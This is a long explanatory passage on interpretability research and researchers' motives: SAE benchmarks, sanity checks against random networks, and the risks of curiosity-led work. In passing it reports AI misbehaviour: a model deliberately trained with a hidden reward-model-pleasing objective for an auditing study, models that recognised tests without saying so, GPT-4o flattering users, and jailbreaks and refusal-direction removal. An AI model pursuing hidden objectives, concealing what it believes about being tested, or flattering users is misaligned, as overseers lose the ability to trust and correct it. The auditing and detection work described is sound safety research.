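A researcher's current topic may also reflect an earlier choice. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The NIH sometimes sets aside two or three million dollars for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money on offer and the topic's distance from their earlier work.

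Scientists mostly applied for targeted grants when the topic was already close to their own. The American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Money mattered much less. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Winning a targeted grant moved scientists towards its topic, but the effect faded after four or five years.

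If interpretability researchers behave similarly, someone who begins to worry about AI may keep working on the same problems for years. Their topic would then reflect their training more than their present motive. Changing topics is probably easier in interpretability, because a researcher can download a different model in an afternoon, while a biologist may need new equipment and staff. The DeepMind team changed its whole direction within about a year, but it looked for problems that suited its members' existing skills, so their training still shaped what they chose.

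### Separating motive from circumstances

Access to models creates a similar difficulty. University researchers usually can't read the activations of a commercial company's best models, so they study public ones. Computing power is a further limit, because analyzing a very large model in detail is expensive. A doctoral student also needs results that reviewers will accept, so a tidy explanation of a small system may be a safer choice than an inconclusive study of deception. The DeepMind team says it considers its access to frontier models, training data and computing power when it chooses projects.

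Circumstances like these could make motive look important when it has no effect. Imagine 60 university researchers, of whom curiosity leads 45 and risk concern leads 15, and 60 company researchers with the proportions reversed. Suppose that 80% of the university researchers study small models and 20% of the company researchers do, whatever their motive. The number of curious researchers who study small models is then

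0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 15 = 39 out of 60, or 65%

and the number of worried researchers who do is

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45 = 21 out of 60, or 35%

A survey that ignored where people worked would find a large difference between the motives, although in this invented example only the workplace matters.

An experiment could provide better evidence. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academic researchers hypothetical grants and asked how each would change their plans. They varied the grants' features at random, so they could separate the effects of length and size from differences between the participants. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made participants care less about speed.

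For interpretability, the experimenters could ask each researcher to plan two year-long projects with identical resources, one that the researcher would find most fascinating and one that they think would most reduce the risk of catastrophe. For each researcher, the experimenters would randomly choose which request came first, whether the resources included full access to a frontier model or only public ones, how much computing power was available, and whether a journal had promised to publish the result. Judges who didn't know which request each plan answered would then classify the system it proposed to study and its research question.

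If the same person's two plans usually differed, this would suggest that the aims lead researchers to plan different work even when circumstances are equal. If the plans were similar but changed with access, access would be the better explanation. Comparing each researcher's own plans would also hold training constant and suit a field with only a few hundred possible participants. However, researchers may not work on the problems they plan to study. To learn which problems they do take up, a company could offer outside researchers access to a frontier model's activations, ask applicants about their motives, choose among them by lottery, and follow all the applicants' projects for several years.

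## Whether curiosity brings different standards of evidence

Two researchers can choose the same problem and still disagree about when they have solved it. In the best-documented case, work on sparse autoencoders, researchers worried about AI risk were slow to make the comparisons that mattered, though some of them later did. This doesn't fit the guess that a worried researcher asks what people can now do that they couldn't do before, while a curious one stops when a network's behaviour makes sense.

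### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose a researcher says that a group of neurons detects curves. Other people could ask four things of this explanation:

1. Plausibility: does it make sense of what the researcher has seen, such as neurons that respond to pictures of curves?
2. Prediction: does it correctly predict what happens when an experimenter changes something inside the network?
3. Replacement: can something built from the explanation alone take over from the neurons without making the network worse?
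4. Usefulness: does it help someone do a task better than a simpler method, or baseline, would?

Plausibility is the easiest standard to test, and the popular automatic scores measure something close to it, but nobody defends it as sufficient. People who study networks as a natural science stress prediction. Olah and colleagues wanted claims about circuits that an experimenter could refute by editing weights, and researchers in Bau's laboratory moved a query from one list to another to see whether the model's answer would change to match. Christiano and Gao, who want complete explanations for the sake of safety, stress replacement. Google DeepMind's team stresses usefulness, though it also accepts a successful prediction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

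Replacement is arguably the most demanding of the four standards, and its best-known advocates are worried about risk. A high standard of explanation is therefore not evidence that a researcher is motivated by curiosity.

### Half a curve detector

The curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1 were an early subject for replacement. Olah's group had written its own version by hand, and Paul Christiano discussed what happened when the group put it into the network. His *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* responded in 2021 to a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Setting the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and the handwritten version recovered half of the loss. The calculation is

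share recovered = (accuracy with replacement − accuracy with neurons removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with neurons removed)

A perfect replacement scores 1, and one that does no better than removing the neurons scores 0. The handwritten detectors scored about 0.5.

Christiano thought that replacing parts of a network without loss was "the right game to be playing", and that a success would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But he had doubts about this result. The sample was small enough for noise to matter, and curve detectors might be among the easiest circuits to understand. Removing neurons might also harm a network far more than training it without them would, in which case even a crude imitation could recover half the loss. He expected more effort to improve the result, because the handwritten version worked in greyscale and the original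 used colour.

Christiano also disagreed with Olah about method. Olah had avoided looking at the model while first writing the replacement, to make cheating less likely. Christiano would have gone back and forth between the two versions, learning from each difference, although the researcher would then have to judge whether they understood the algorithm they had written. He cared about this because he was "very scared" of a powerful AI doing something deliberately destructive.

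The replacement test can pass an incomplete explanation, however carefully researchers run it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X. One researcher decides that only A matters, removes B, and finds the output unchanged. Another decides that only B matters, removes A, and finds the same. Both explanations pass the test perfectly, though each misses half of the mechanism.

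Prediction exposes the mistake. Suppose the input is 0 and the experimenter forces one part to be 1:

| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Real network | 1 | 1 |

Large networks often have such backup parts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

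### What people hoped for from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team started working on SAEs because SAEs might offer a readable version of any activation, which would make much of interpretability easier. A probe finds only concepts that a researcher has already thought to look for and collected examples of, whereas an SAE needs no labelled examples and so might find concepts that nobody had suspected.

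The difficulty was how to tell whether it had found the right ones, since no list of a model's true concepts exists. Researchers measured other things. If h is a list of activations and ĥ is the SAE's rebuilt version of it, training makes this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers considered an SAE better if it rebuilt the activations more accurately with the same number of features. They could also feed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse its predictions became. This is a weak form of replacement, because an SAE can rebuild activations well from features that nobody understands.

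Plausibility was scored automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the feature's score measures how well it does.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team pointed out in 2025 research notes that the average of these scores can mislead. An SAE might have 1,000 features, of which 990 are easy to describe and each active 1% of the time, while the other 10 make no sense and are always active. A researcher who samples features at random will find 99% of them clear. But at any moment about 10 clear features and all 10 senseless ones are active, so only about half of the active features are readable.

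In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team later concluded that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. It had found designs that lowered the reconstruction error, but it couldn't say how low the error had to be or what an SAE with that error could be used for.

### SAEs against simpler methods

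Smith and Rajamanoharan's group reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible. They chose to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and trained classifiers on 4,046 examples. Some were harmful requests with "jailbreaks", added text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that were not in the training data.

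| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training examples |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar kinds of example, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE features after extra training on chat data | Closed about half of the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the activations the SAE rebuilt | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples |

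The last row suggests that the SAE had thrown away information the task required. The researchers couldn't say why SAE features did badly. The SAE might have learned the concept poorly, or the model might have no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the SAE was working as intended, and the probe had combined many concepts into a useful mixture. An explanation can therefore fail the usefulness test without being false. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and negative results from other groups, and speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

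SAEs did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial formatting, such as ending in brackets, which a classifier could exploit. The researchers then fixed the data, which may have helped the rival probes too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to a collection of standard classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

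*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader comparison. It took 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models and had another language model write passages with and without each concept. To make detection harder, some passages used a related word in a different sense. In the detection task, a method had to identify which passages contained the concept. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

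In the steering task, a method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The overall score was

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score badly.

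| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| A new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average activations with the concept minus those without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
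| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words, which uses no model internals, beat the labelled SAE features by a wide margin, though part of its success came from statistical patterns in machine-written text. Comparing the two SAE rows also shows that much of the detection failure came from poor labels. When Wu and colleagues used their examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but the automatic description had pointed to the wrong one. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

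Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) examined labels in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several forums, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because the researchers selected features with clear matches and used simpler topics, on which prompting scores rose too.

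Jørgensen and Hansen also found that their features steered the model nearly as well when they skipped the step that selected for an effect on its output. A feature that was active in posts about a topic usually pushed the model towards that topic, so a careful test of plausibility helped predict what an intervention would do. They don't recommend SAE steering for products, since they regard it as controlled damage to the model, but they value it as a way to check that a label is right.

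### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test an interpretability method by running it on something with nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis showed places in its brain that appeared to respond, because the neuroscientists had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for the number. If 5% of meaningless comparisons look significant by chance, 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false discoveries.

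*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to neural networks. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has been through no training. If a method produces an equally good explanation for it, the explanation is probably not about anything the trained network learned. The paper proposes running the method on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

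With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If six of them matched the trained network, p would be 7/101, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The words themselves carry much of this information, and enough of it remains after passing through random layers for a probe to find it.

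The third experiment gave a better result for the trained network. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small model, estimated the latitude and longitude of named places. The initial representations of the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers increased it slightly, and by the last layer the difference between the two was far larger than chance would explain. Comparison with random networks can therefore support a claim as well as refute one, and it separates what a model has computed from what was already in its input.

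Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For each SAE they sampled 100 features and scored their descriptions automatically. The random copies scored lower among the smallest models, but in the largest model the trained and random versions' scores overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in another condition, where each occurrence of a word entered the model as different random numbers.

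Even a random network receives consistent words as input, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a single word, and a language model can describe that feature perfectly. Heap and colleagues saw a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, whereas those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models.

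In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with constrained random parts came close to ordinary ones:

| Measure | With random parts | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
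| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The researchers tried three versions. In one, training could still turn each feature's direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. That allows a fairly large change, so calling all three versions "random" is slightly too strong.

They also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features and gave each SAE exactly the right number of features to find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered almost all of the features when they were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

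### Who left out the comparisons

These gaps are hard to blame on curiosity, because many of the people involved were worried about risk. The DeepMind team already hoped to make AGI go well when it spent 2024 improving reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an influential early paper, acknowledges the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS, all of which support AI safety research. Funding doesn't establish anyone's motive, but it shows that much of the support for SAEs came from people who wanted AI to be safe.

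Hope that a technique will work may explain more about researchers' standards of evidence than either curiosity or concern for safety does. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs initially misled the researchers. When they tried hard to find a strong baseline, the advantage kept disappearing, which was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" Someone can become this attached to a technique because it is beautiful or because it might save lives.

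Some researchers did include controls. Anthropic's 2023 study compared a one-layer model with a random one, and the automatic scores differed between the two. Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrowed in larger models, so researchers had to repeat the check as models grew.

The two academic fields nearest to SAE research had learned the same lesson years earlier. Kim had written about tools that gave indistinguishable explanations for trained and untrained image networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that language researchers knew by 2019 that probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Those researchers responded with controls and stricter probes.

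Saphra and Wiegreffe think a social split kept such lessons from spreading. Academic interpretability of language models had its own workshop from 2018 and a track at a main conference from 2020. The newer mechanistic community came largely from outside the field, often drawn by arguments about existential risk. Until mid-2023 it mostly shared its results on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. The academics complained that newcomers ignored their work and reinvented their methods. For example, one popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Two groups had already used the method on neural networks in 2020.

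Concern about risk contributed directly to the split. Some people in the alignment community argued against publication because interpretability might help developers build more dangerous systems. Withholding publication would also have kept findings from reviewers who knew the older literature.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe their own research community and a newer neighbouring one, relying mainly on public posts, panel discussions and publication venues. They didn't count citations or compare how often each group used controls. They write that both groups are motivated by curiosity and social responsibility. If that's right, different publication habits explain the different standards better than curiosity does. The corrections don't divide neatly by motive either. The DeepMind team produced one of the most damaging results about its own programme, and Open Philanthropy partly funded AxBench.

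### What task scores select for

Comparisons with baselines can also create the problem yogesh warned about, in which projects survive or fail based on their task scores. The essay recommends choosing openly between understanding the machine and improving the score.

In AxBench, prompting scored highest on the steering task, but it explains nothing about the inside of a model. A laboratory that funded only the highest-scoring method would therefore have stopped studying model internals. Its conclusion about the linear probe would also have depended on the task it chose, because the probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

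yogesh extends his complaint about natural language autoencoders to activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations, because they too are closer to an interface than to an explanation.

So far, only an argument and some examples support this selection effect, since nobody has tracked which projects lost support and why. The DeepMind team cut back its SAE work after poor results on tasks, but it kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for, which SAEs seemed good at. A baseline for that kind of discovery is hard to define.

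*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports judging explanations by their use, but warns that a score on a useful task can also be an artefact if nobody checks it against a random network or reports its uncertainty. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This leaves a curious researcher free to explore, as long as claims about the network are properly tested before anyone relies on them.

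Prediction is probably the test that best suits both sides. One example in the DeepMind team's post is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. The experiment can disprove a claim about the model's mechanism, and the result matters to anyone who relies on the refusals.

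## Whether curiosity-led research makes AI safer or more dangerous

Even an explanation of a model that passes every test does nothing for safety unless somebody uses it, and somebody else may use it to make AI more powerful. Research usually takes effect through a chain of people with different motives, so the best evidence of its effects comes from tracing particular ideas from one person to the next.

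### From mixed neurons to an audit

One well-documented line of research led from neurons with several meanings to an exercise in finding a model's hidden goal. Part of it began outside AI, in the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They found that a program learned similar edge detectors when it had to describe photographs of nature using only a few active elements at a time. Their method, sparse coding, is an ancestor of the sparse autoencoder.

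While cataloguing the parts of an image network, Olah's group found neurons that respond to several unrelated features. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Anthropic and others then trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features, first in small language models and later in a commercial one. Curiosity is easiest to see in the early work and concern about risk in the later work, though Olah seems to have had both motives throughout.

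The safety use came in 2025, when Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases, including a supposed liking for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit most of these biases and left a few out.
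3. They checked whether the model also exploited the ones they had left out. It did, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed reward models liked.
4. They gave the model to four teams that knew nothing about the goal or the training, and asked them to look for worrying behaviour and its cause.

The three teams that found the goal could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. SAEs helped because some features responded to text about reward models' biases, which gave investigators a clue and a way to search for the invented documents. But the successful teams also analysed the training data directly and used prompts meant to make the model reveal its goal, so they might have succeeded without SAEs.

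Later work partly removed the advantage that the invented documents gave the investigators. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool with two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. One part turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but nothing directly rewards it for being true or readable.

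Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool whose forerunners include SAEs. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents equipped with the tool did better than the baselines, and they could succeed even without the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used it in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. The tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

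It is harder to say how much of this depended on the original question. Shone and Dunlap found that a model's ordinary neurons, without an SAE, can help an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning has hidden. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the theory that inspired SAEs may be partly wrong, and there may always have been a more direct route to the audit. Curiosity contributed to a safety tool, but the history doesn't show that the tool would have been missing or late without it.

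### Questions without a use so far

MIRI's researchers included the five-and-ten problem in their 2018 series, but no method that developers are known to use for making AI systems safer depends on a solution to it. In a discussion under the DeepMind team's post, Ngo wrote that much of the "old guard" seemed to have given up on the ideal of fundamental progress in understanding intelligence, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer considered such progress plausible. Ngo disagrees with Yudkowsky. Most people who worked on these problems were motivated by concern about risk, so curiosity isn't solely to blame for the lack of results. The work may still prove useful.

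Even the successful line of research had smaller dead ends. Olah recalled in 2019 that his first three years or so of studying networks' internals included many false starts, such as visualising very small networks. He was excited by DeepDream, a technique that makes a network exaggerate the patterns it detects in a picture, but needed about two more years to work out how to use it as a scientific tool.

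Abandoned projects like these rarely appear in arguments about the value of curiosity. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts encourages his colleagues with a list of fields once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. The list shows that an obscure subject can become important, but estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many obscure subjects stayed obscure. The atomic bomb also counts against the hope that useful science will make the world safer.

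### Potts's replies to sceptics

Potts wrote the essay in August 2025 for a meeting of interpretability researchers. In it, he responds to some sceptics who think a powerful network must be too complicated to explain. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee success.

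Other sceptics say that AI is engineering and can do without theory. Potts compares this to epidemiologists saying they don't need genetics. A related objection is based on the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts responds with the example of how language models keep track of word order. Early models gave each position in a text its own fixed code, which worked poorly for long texts. Researchers studied what the models had learned and found better codes, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. The Bitter Lesson doesn't count against this work, because the researchers used analysis to find a method that scales.

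Potts takes the objection about safety most seriously. He wrote that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer, and that he had no success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required finding circuits inside the model. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to fail eventually.

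They began to fail within months, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests and Lindsey's team used steering to get around the problem. That case and the audit of Opus 4.6 are close to the success story Potts was missing. Lindsey now describes interpretability as necessary for current safety work. This is an insider's judgement, but it is based on actual investigations. No one yet knows how much these investigations have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

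### What grants and patents show

Medical research offers better data, because its funders record failures as well as successes. Li, Azoulay and Sampat followed 365,380 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007 in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (2017). They looked for patents that acknowledged a grant directly, and for private companies' patents that cited an article the grant funded.

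| Link between grant and patent | Any life-science patent | Patent on an approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| The patent acknowledges the grant | 8.4% of grants | Under 1% |
| A private-sector patent cites an article from the grant | 31% | 5% |

The second kind of link was almost four times as common as the first, so most of the practical use came from people other than the scientists who did the research.

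There is no agreed definition of basic research, so Li and colleagues tried several. Under one definition, a grant counted as applied if its abstract mentioned a disease. Companies' patents cited work from 35% of the applied grants and 30% of the others. The rates were virtually identical for research on patients and other research, and the rate for studies of simple organisms was close to that for more complex ones. Grants not aimed at a disease led to a similar share of drug patents, though possibly more slowly. The results contradict the view that basic research is a waste, but give little support to the claim that it is much more productive than applied research.

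This is only partly encouraging for AI safety. The study classified grants mostly by their abstracts, which justify the research but don't reveal the researchers' motives, and every grant had satisfied an agency whose purpose is health. The study therefore provides little evidence about research that ignores usefulness altogether. Companies also cite articles for legal reasons, and may cite work that didn't influence them. Most importantly, a patent shows that somebody found a use for the research but not whether that use did any good, so a similar study of interpretability would count a faster chatbot and a better lie detector as equal successes.

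Freedom to explore may matter more than whether a topic is basic or applied. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of accomplished life scientists in the United States. One group had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for longer, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The other depended on NIH grants, which require more detailed proposals and have shorter review cycles. The Hughes scientists produced about 40% more articles than predicted from the comparison with the NIH group, and nearly twice as many articles in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often.

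The blog Nintil suggests that an effect this large may be too good to be true. The institute chooses a small elite, and comparing them with similar scientists can't fully correct for whatever its judges noticed in them. Azoulay himself has said it is unclear how well the model would work on a larger scale. A researcher motivated by fear could also use such freedom just as effectively as one motivated by curiosity. The study is more an argument against checking on good researchers too often, including through the DeepMind team's two-week limit, than an argument for any particular motive.

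### Breakthroughs that come too late

Medical research can usually tolerate long delays before a discovery is used. Li and colleagues count a patent that cites a grant fifteen years later as a success, but a safety discovery that took that long could come too late for the AI systems it was meant for.

An example with invented figures shows how much this changes. One researcher follows an open-ended question that has a 2% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 100 units of risk reduction. Another has a 50% chance of making a modest improvement worth 3 units. Their expected gains are

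0.02 × 100 = 2.0

0.50 × 3 = 1.5

The long shot is the better choice, even though it almost always fails. But if only half of such breakthroughs would arrive before dangerous AI does, its value falls to

0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.0

and the modest project wins. The two are equal if 75% of breakthroughs would arrive in time.

The calculation assumes that the modest improvement will still work when people need it. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that methods nobody understands may stop working when AI systems change. If half of the modest improvements failed this way, their expected value would be 0.75, and the long shot would again be worth more, even with half the breakthroughs arriving late. Two researchers could therefore agree about the history of science but choose differently because they disagree about when AGI will arrive and how much it will resemble today's models.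 Nobody has good estimates of the 2% or the 100 either.

### Whether curiosity created the danger

Ngo's case for open-ended science drew a reply, apparently from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. Dai agreed that curiosity often drives important discoveries, but asked whether it was also "what got humanity into its current mess". On this view, curiosity mainly drove AI progress until perhaps the last few years, when money and power became the main motives.

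Dai would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within AI safety. The reason is a distinction in Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* between problems that company leaders and governments can recognise and ones they can't. Leaders probably won't release a system with an unsolved problem they can see, but they may well release one with a problem they can't see. Suppose a company holds back a model because it keeps lying to testers. A researcher fixes the lying, and the company releases the model with a subtler fault that nobody in charge understands. The fix has made the world more dangerous by bringing the release forward. Avoiding this requires strategy, and Dai doubts that curiosity provides enough of it when the world is changing quickly.

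The argument also applies to researchers motivated by worry about risk, who tend to choose problems that a company's leaders can easily recognise, such as lying, resisting shutdown and cheating on tests. Someone studying an obscure question for pleasure may be less likely to remove the last visible obstacle to a release, but they are also unlikely to notice if they do.

Ngo answered that early AI researchers really were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning paused this effort. Researchers began to improve scores by making networks larger, without asking why they worked. If so, the danger came from abandoning curiosity. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make a theory fit the past, so he proposed a test. If he is right, many researchers would once have avoided deep learning because it gave no insight into the mind. He suspected that they had, but he hadn't checked.

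History partly supports both accounts. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, has often said that he wanted to understand how the brain learns, which fits Dai's account. Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, and companies then spent enormous sums on enlarging it, which fits Ngo's. Curiosity seems to have led to some of the basic ideas, but not to the spending or the haste. However, these are a few well-known cases, and nobody has measured how much each motive contributed.

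Ngo and Dai also disagree about what to do next. Dai concedes that people are very bad at the careful reasoning about consequences that good strategy seems to require. Ngo takes that as a reason to prefer plans that require less of it. In his exchange with Shah under the DeepMind team's post, Ngo said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether RLHF, safety tests and most governance work did more good than harm. Shah expects engineering work to reduce risk substantially overall. He gives almost any group in AI safety, including the scientists, at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he agreed that the scientists are less likely to do so.

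### Better models from interpretability

If research on networks' internals were robustly good, it should do little to speed up the development of more powerful AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Bill Gates in an interview that the little people understood about models had been "very helpful in improving these things". He gave no details in that remark, and "improving" could include making models safer, but others have documented specific cases.

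The clearest example concerns induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs", looks at the word after it, and raises the probability of "Dalloway". State space models, which read a text with a fixed-size memory, were bad at this. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used small artificial tasks, one modelled on induction heads, to find out what these models lacked. The models couldn't easily recall earlier words or compare words across a text. The researchers designed a new component, H3, to do both, and it nearly closed the gap to transformers in ordinary language modelling.

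Potts adds a later design called BASED and the discovery of register tokens. Researchers noticed that some image networks were using patches of empty background as scratch space for calculations, which spoiled their internal map of the picture. Giving the networks a few spare slots for these calculations made the maps cleaner and improved performance. Potts considers these results successes, though someone who fears more capable AI would see them as drawbacks. None of them changed the field as much as larger networks and more data did.

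Motive doesn't predict these effects very well. The company that described induction heads presents its interpretability research as a foundation for safety, but other people used its finding to build a better competitor to the transformer. Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that this is hard to avoid. He expects the inside of AI systems to be "an incredible mess", and he thinks anyone who understands it well enough to give an AI the right goals will also know how to make it more powerful.

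This possibility can be added to the earlier example. Suppose there is a chance q that the breakthrough does 100 units of harm instead of 100 units of good. Its expected value, leaving the deadline aside, is then

0.02 × (100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q) = 2 − 4q

If q is more than 12.5%, this falls below the modest project's 1.5. The modest project may also do harm, but with these figures a fairly small chance of helping the wrong side can cancel the advantage of a long shot.

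### Olah's bet on understanding

Olah accepts that interpretability probably speeds up AI progress, but he thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. According to a 2019 summary of his views, which he called pretty accurate, developers at the time improved their models largely by trying many changes and keeping whatever scored best. If they understood why a model worked, they could design the next one deliberately and would know more about how it might fail. They would also be more alarmed by models nobody understood, just as people who have seen an engineer calculate a bridge's loads would worry about one built by piling up wood.

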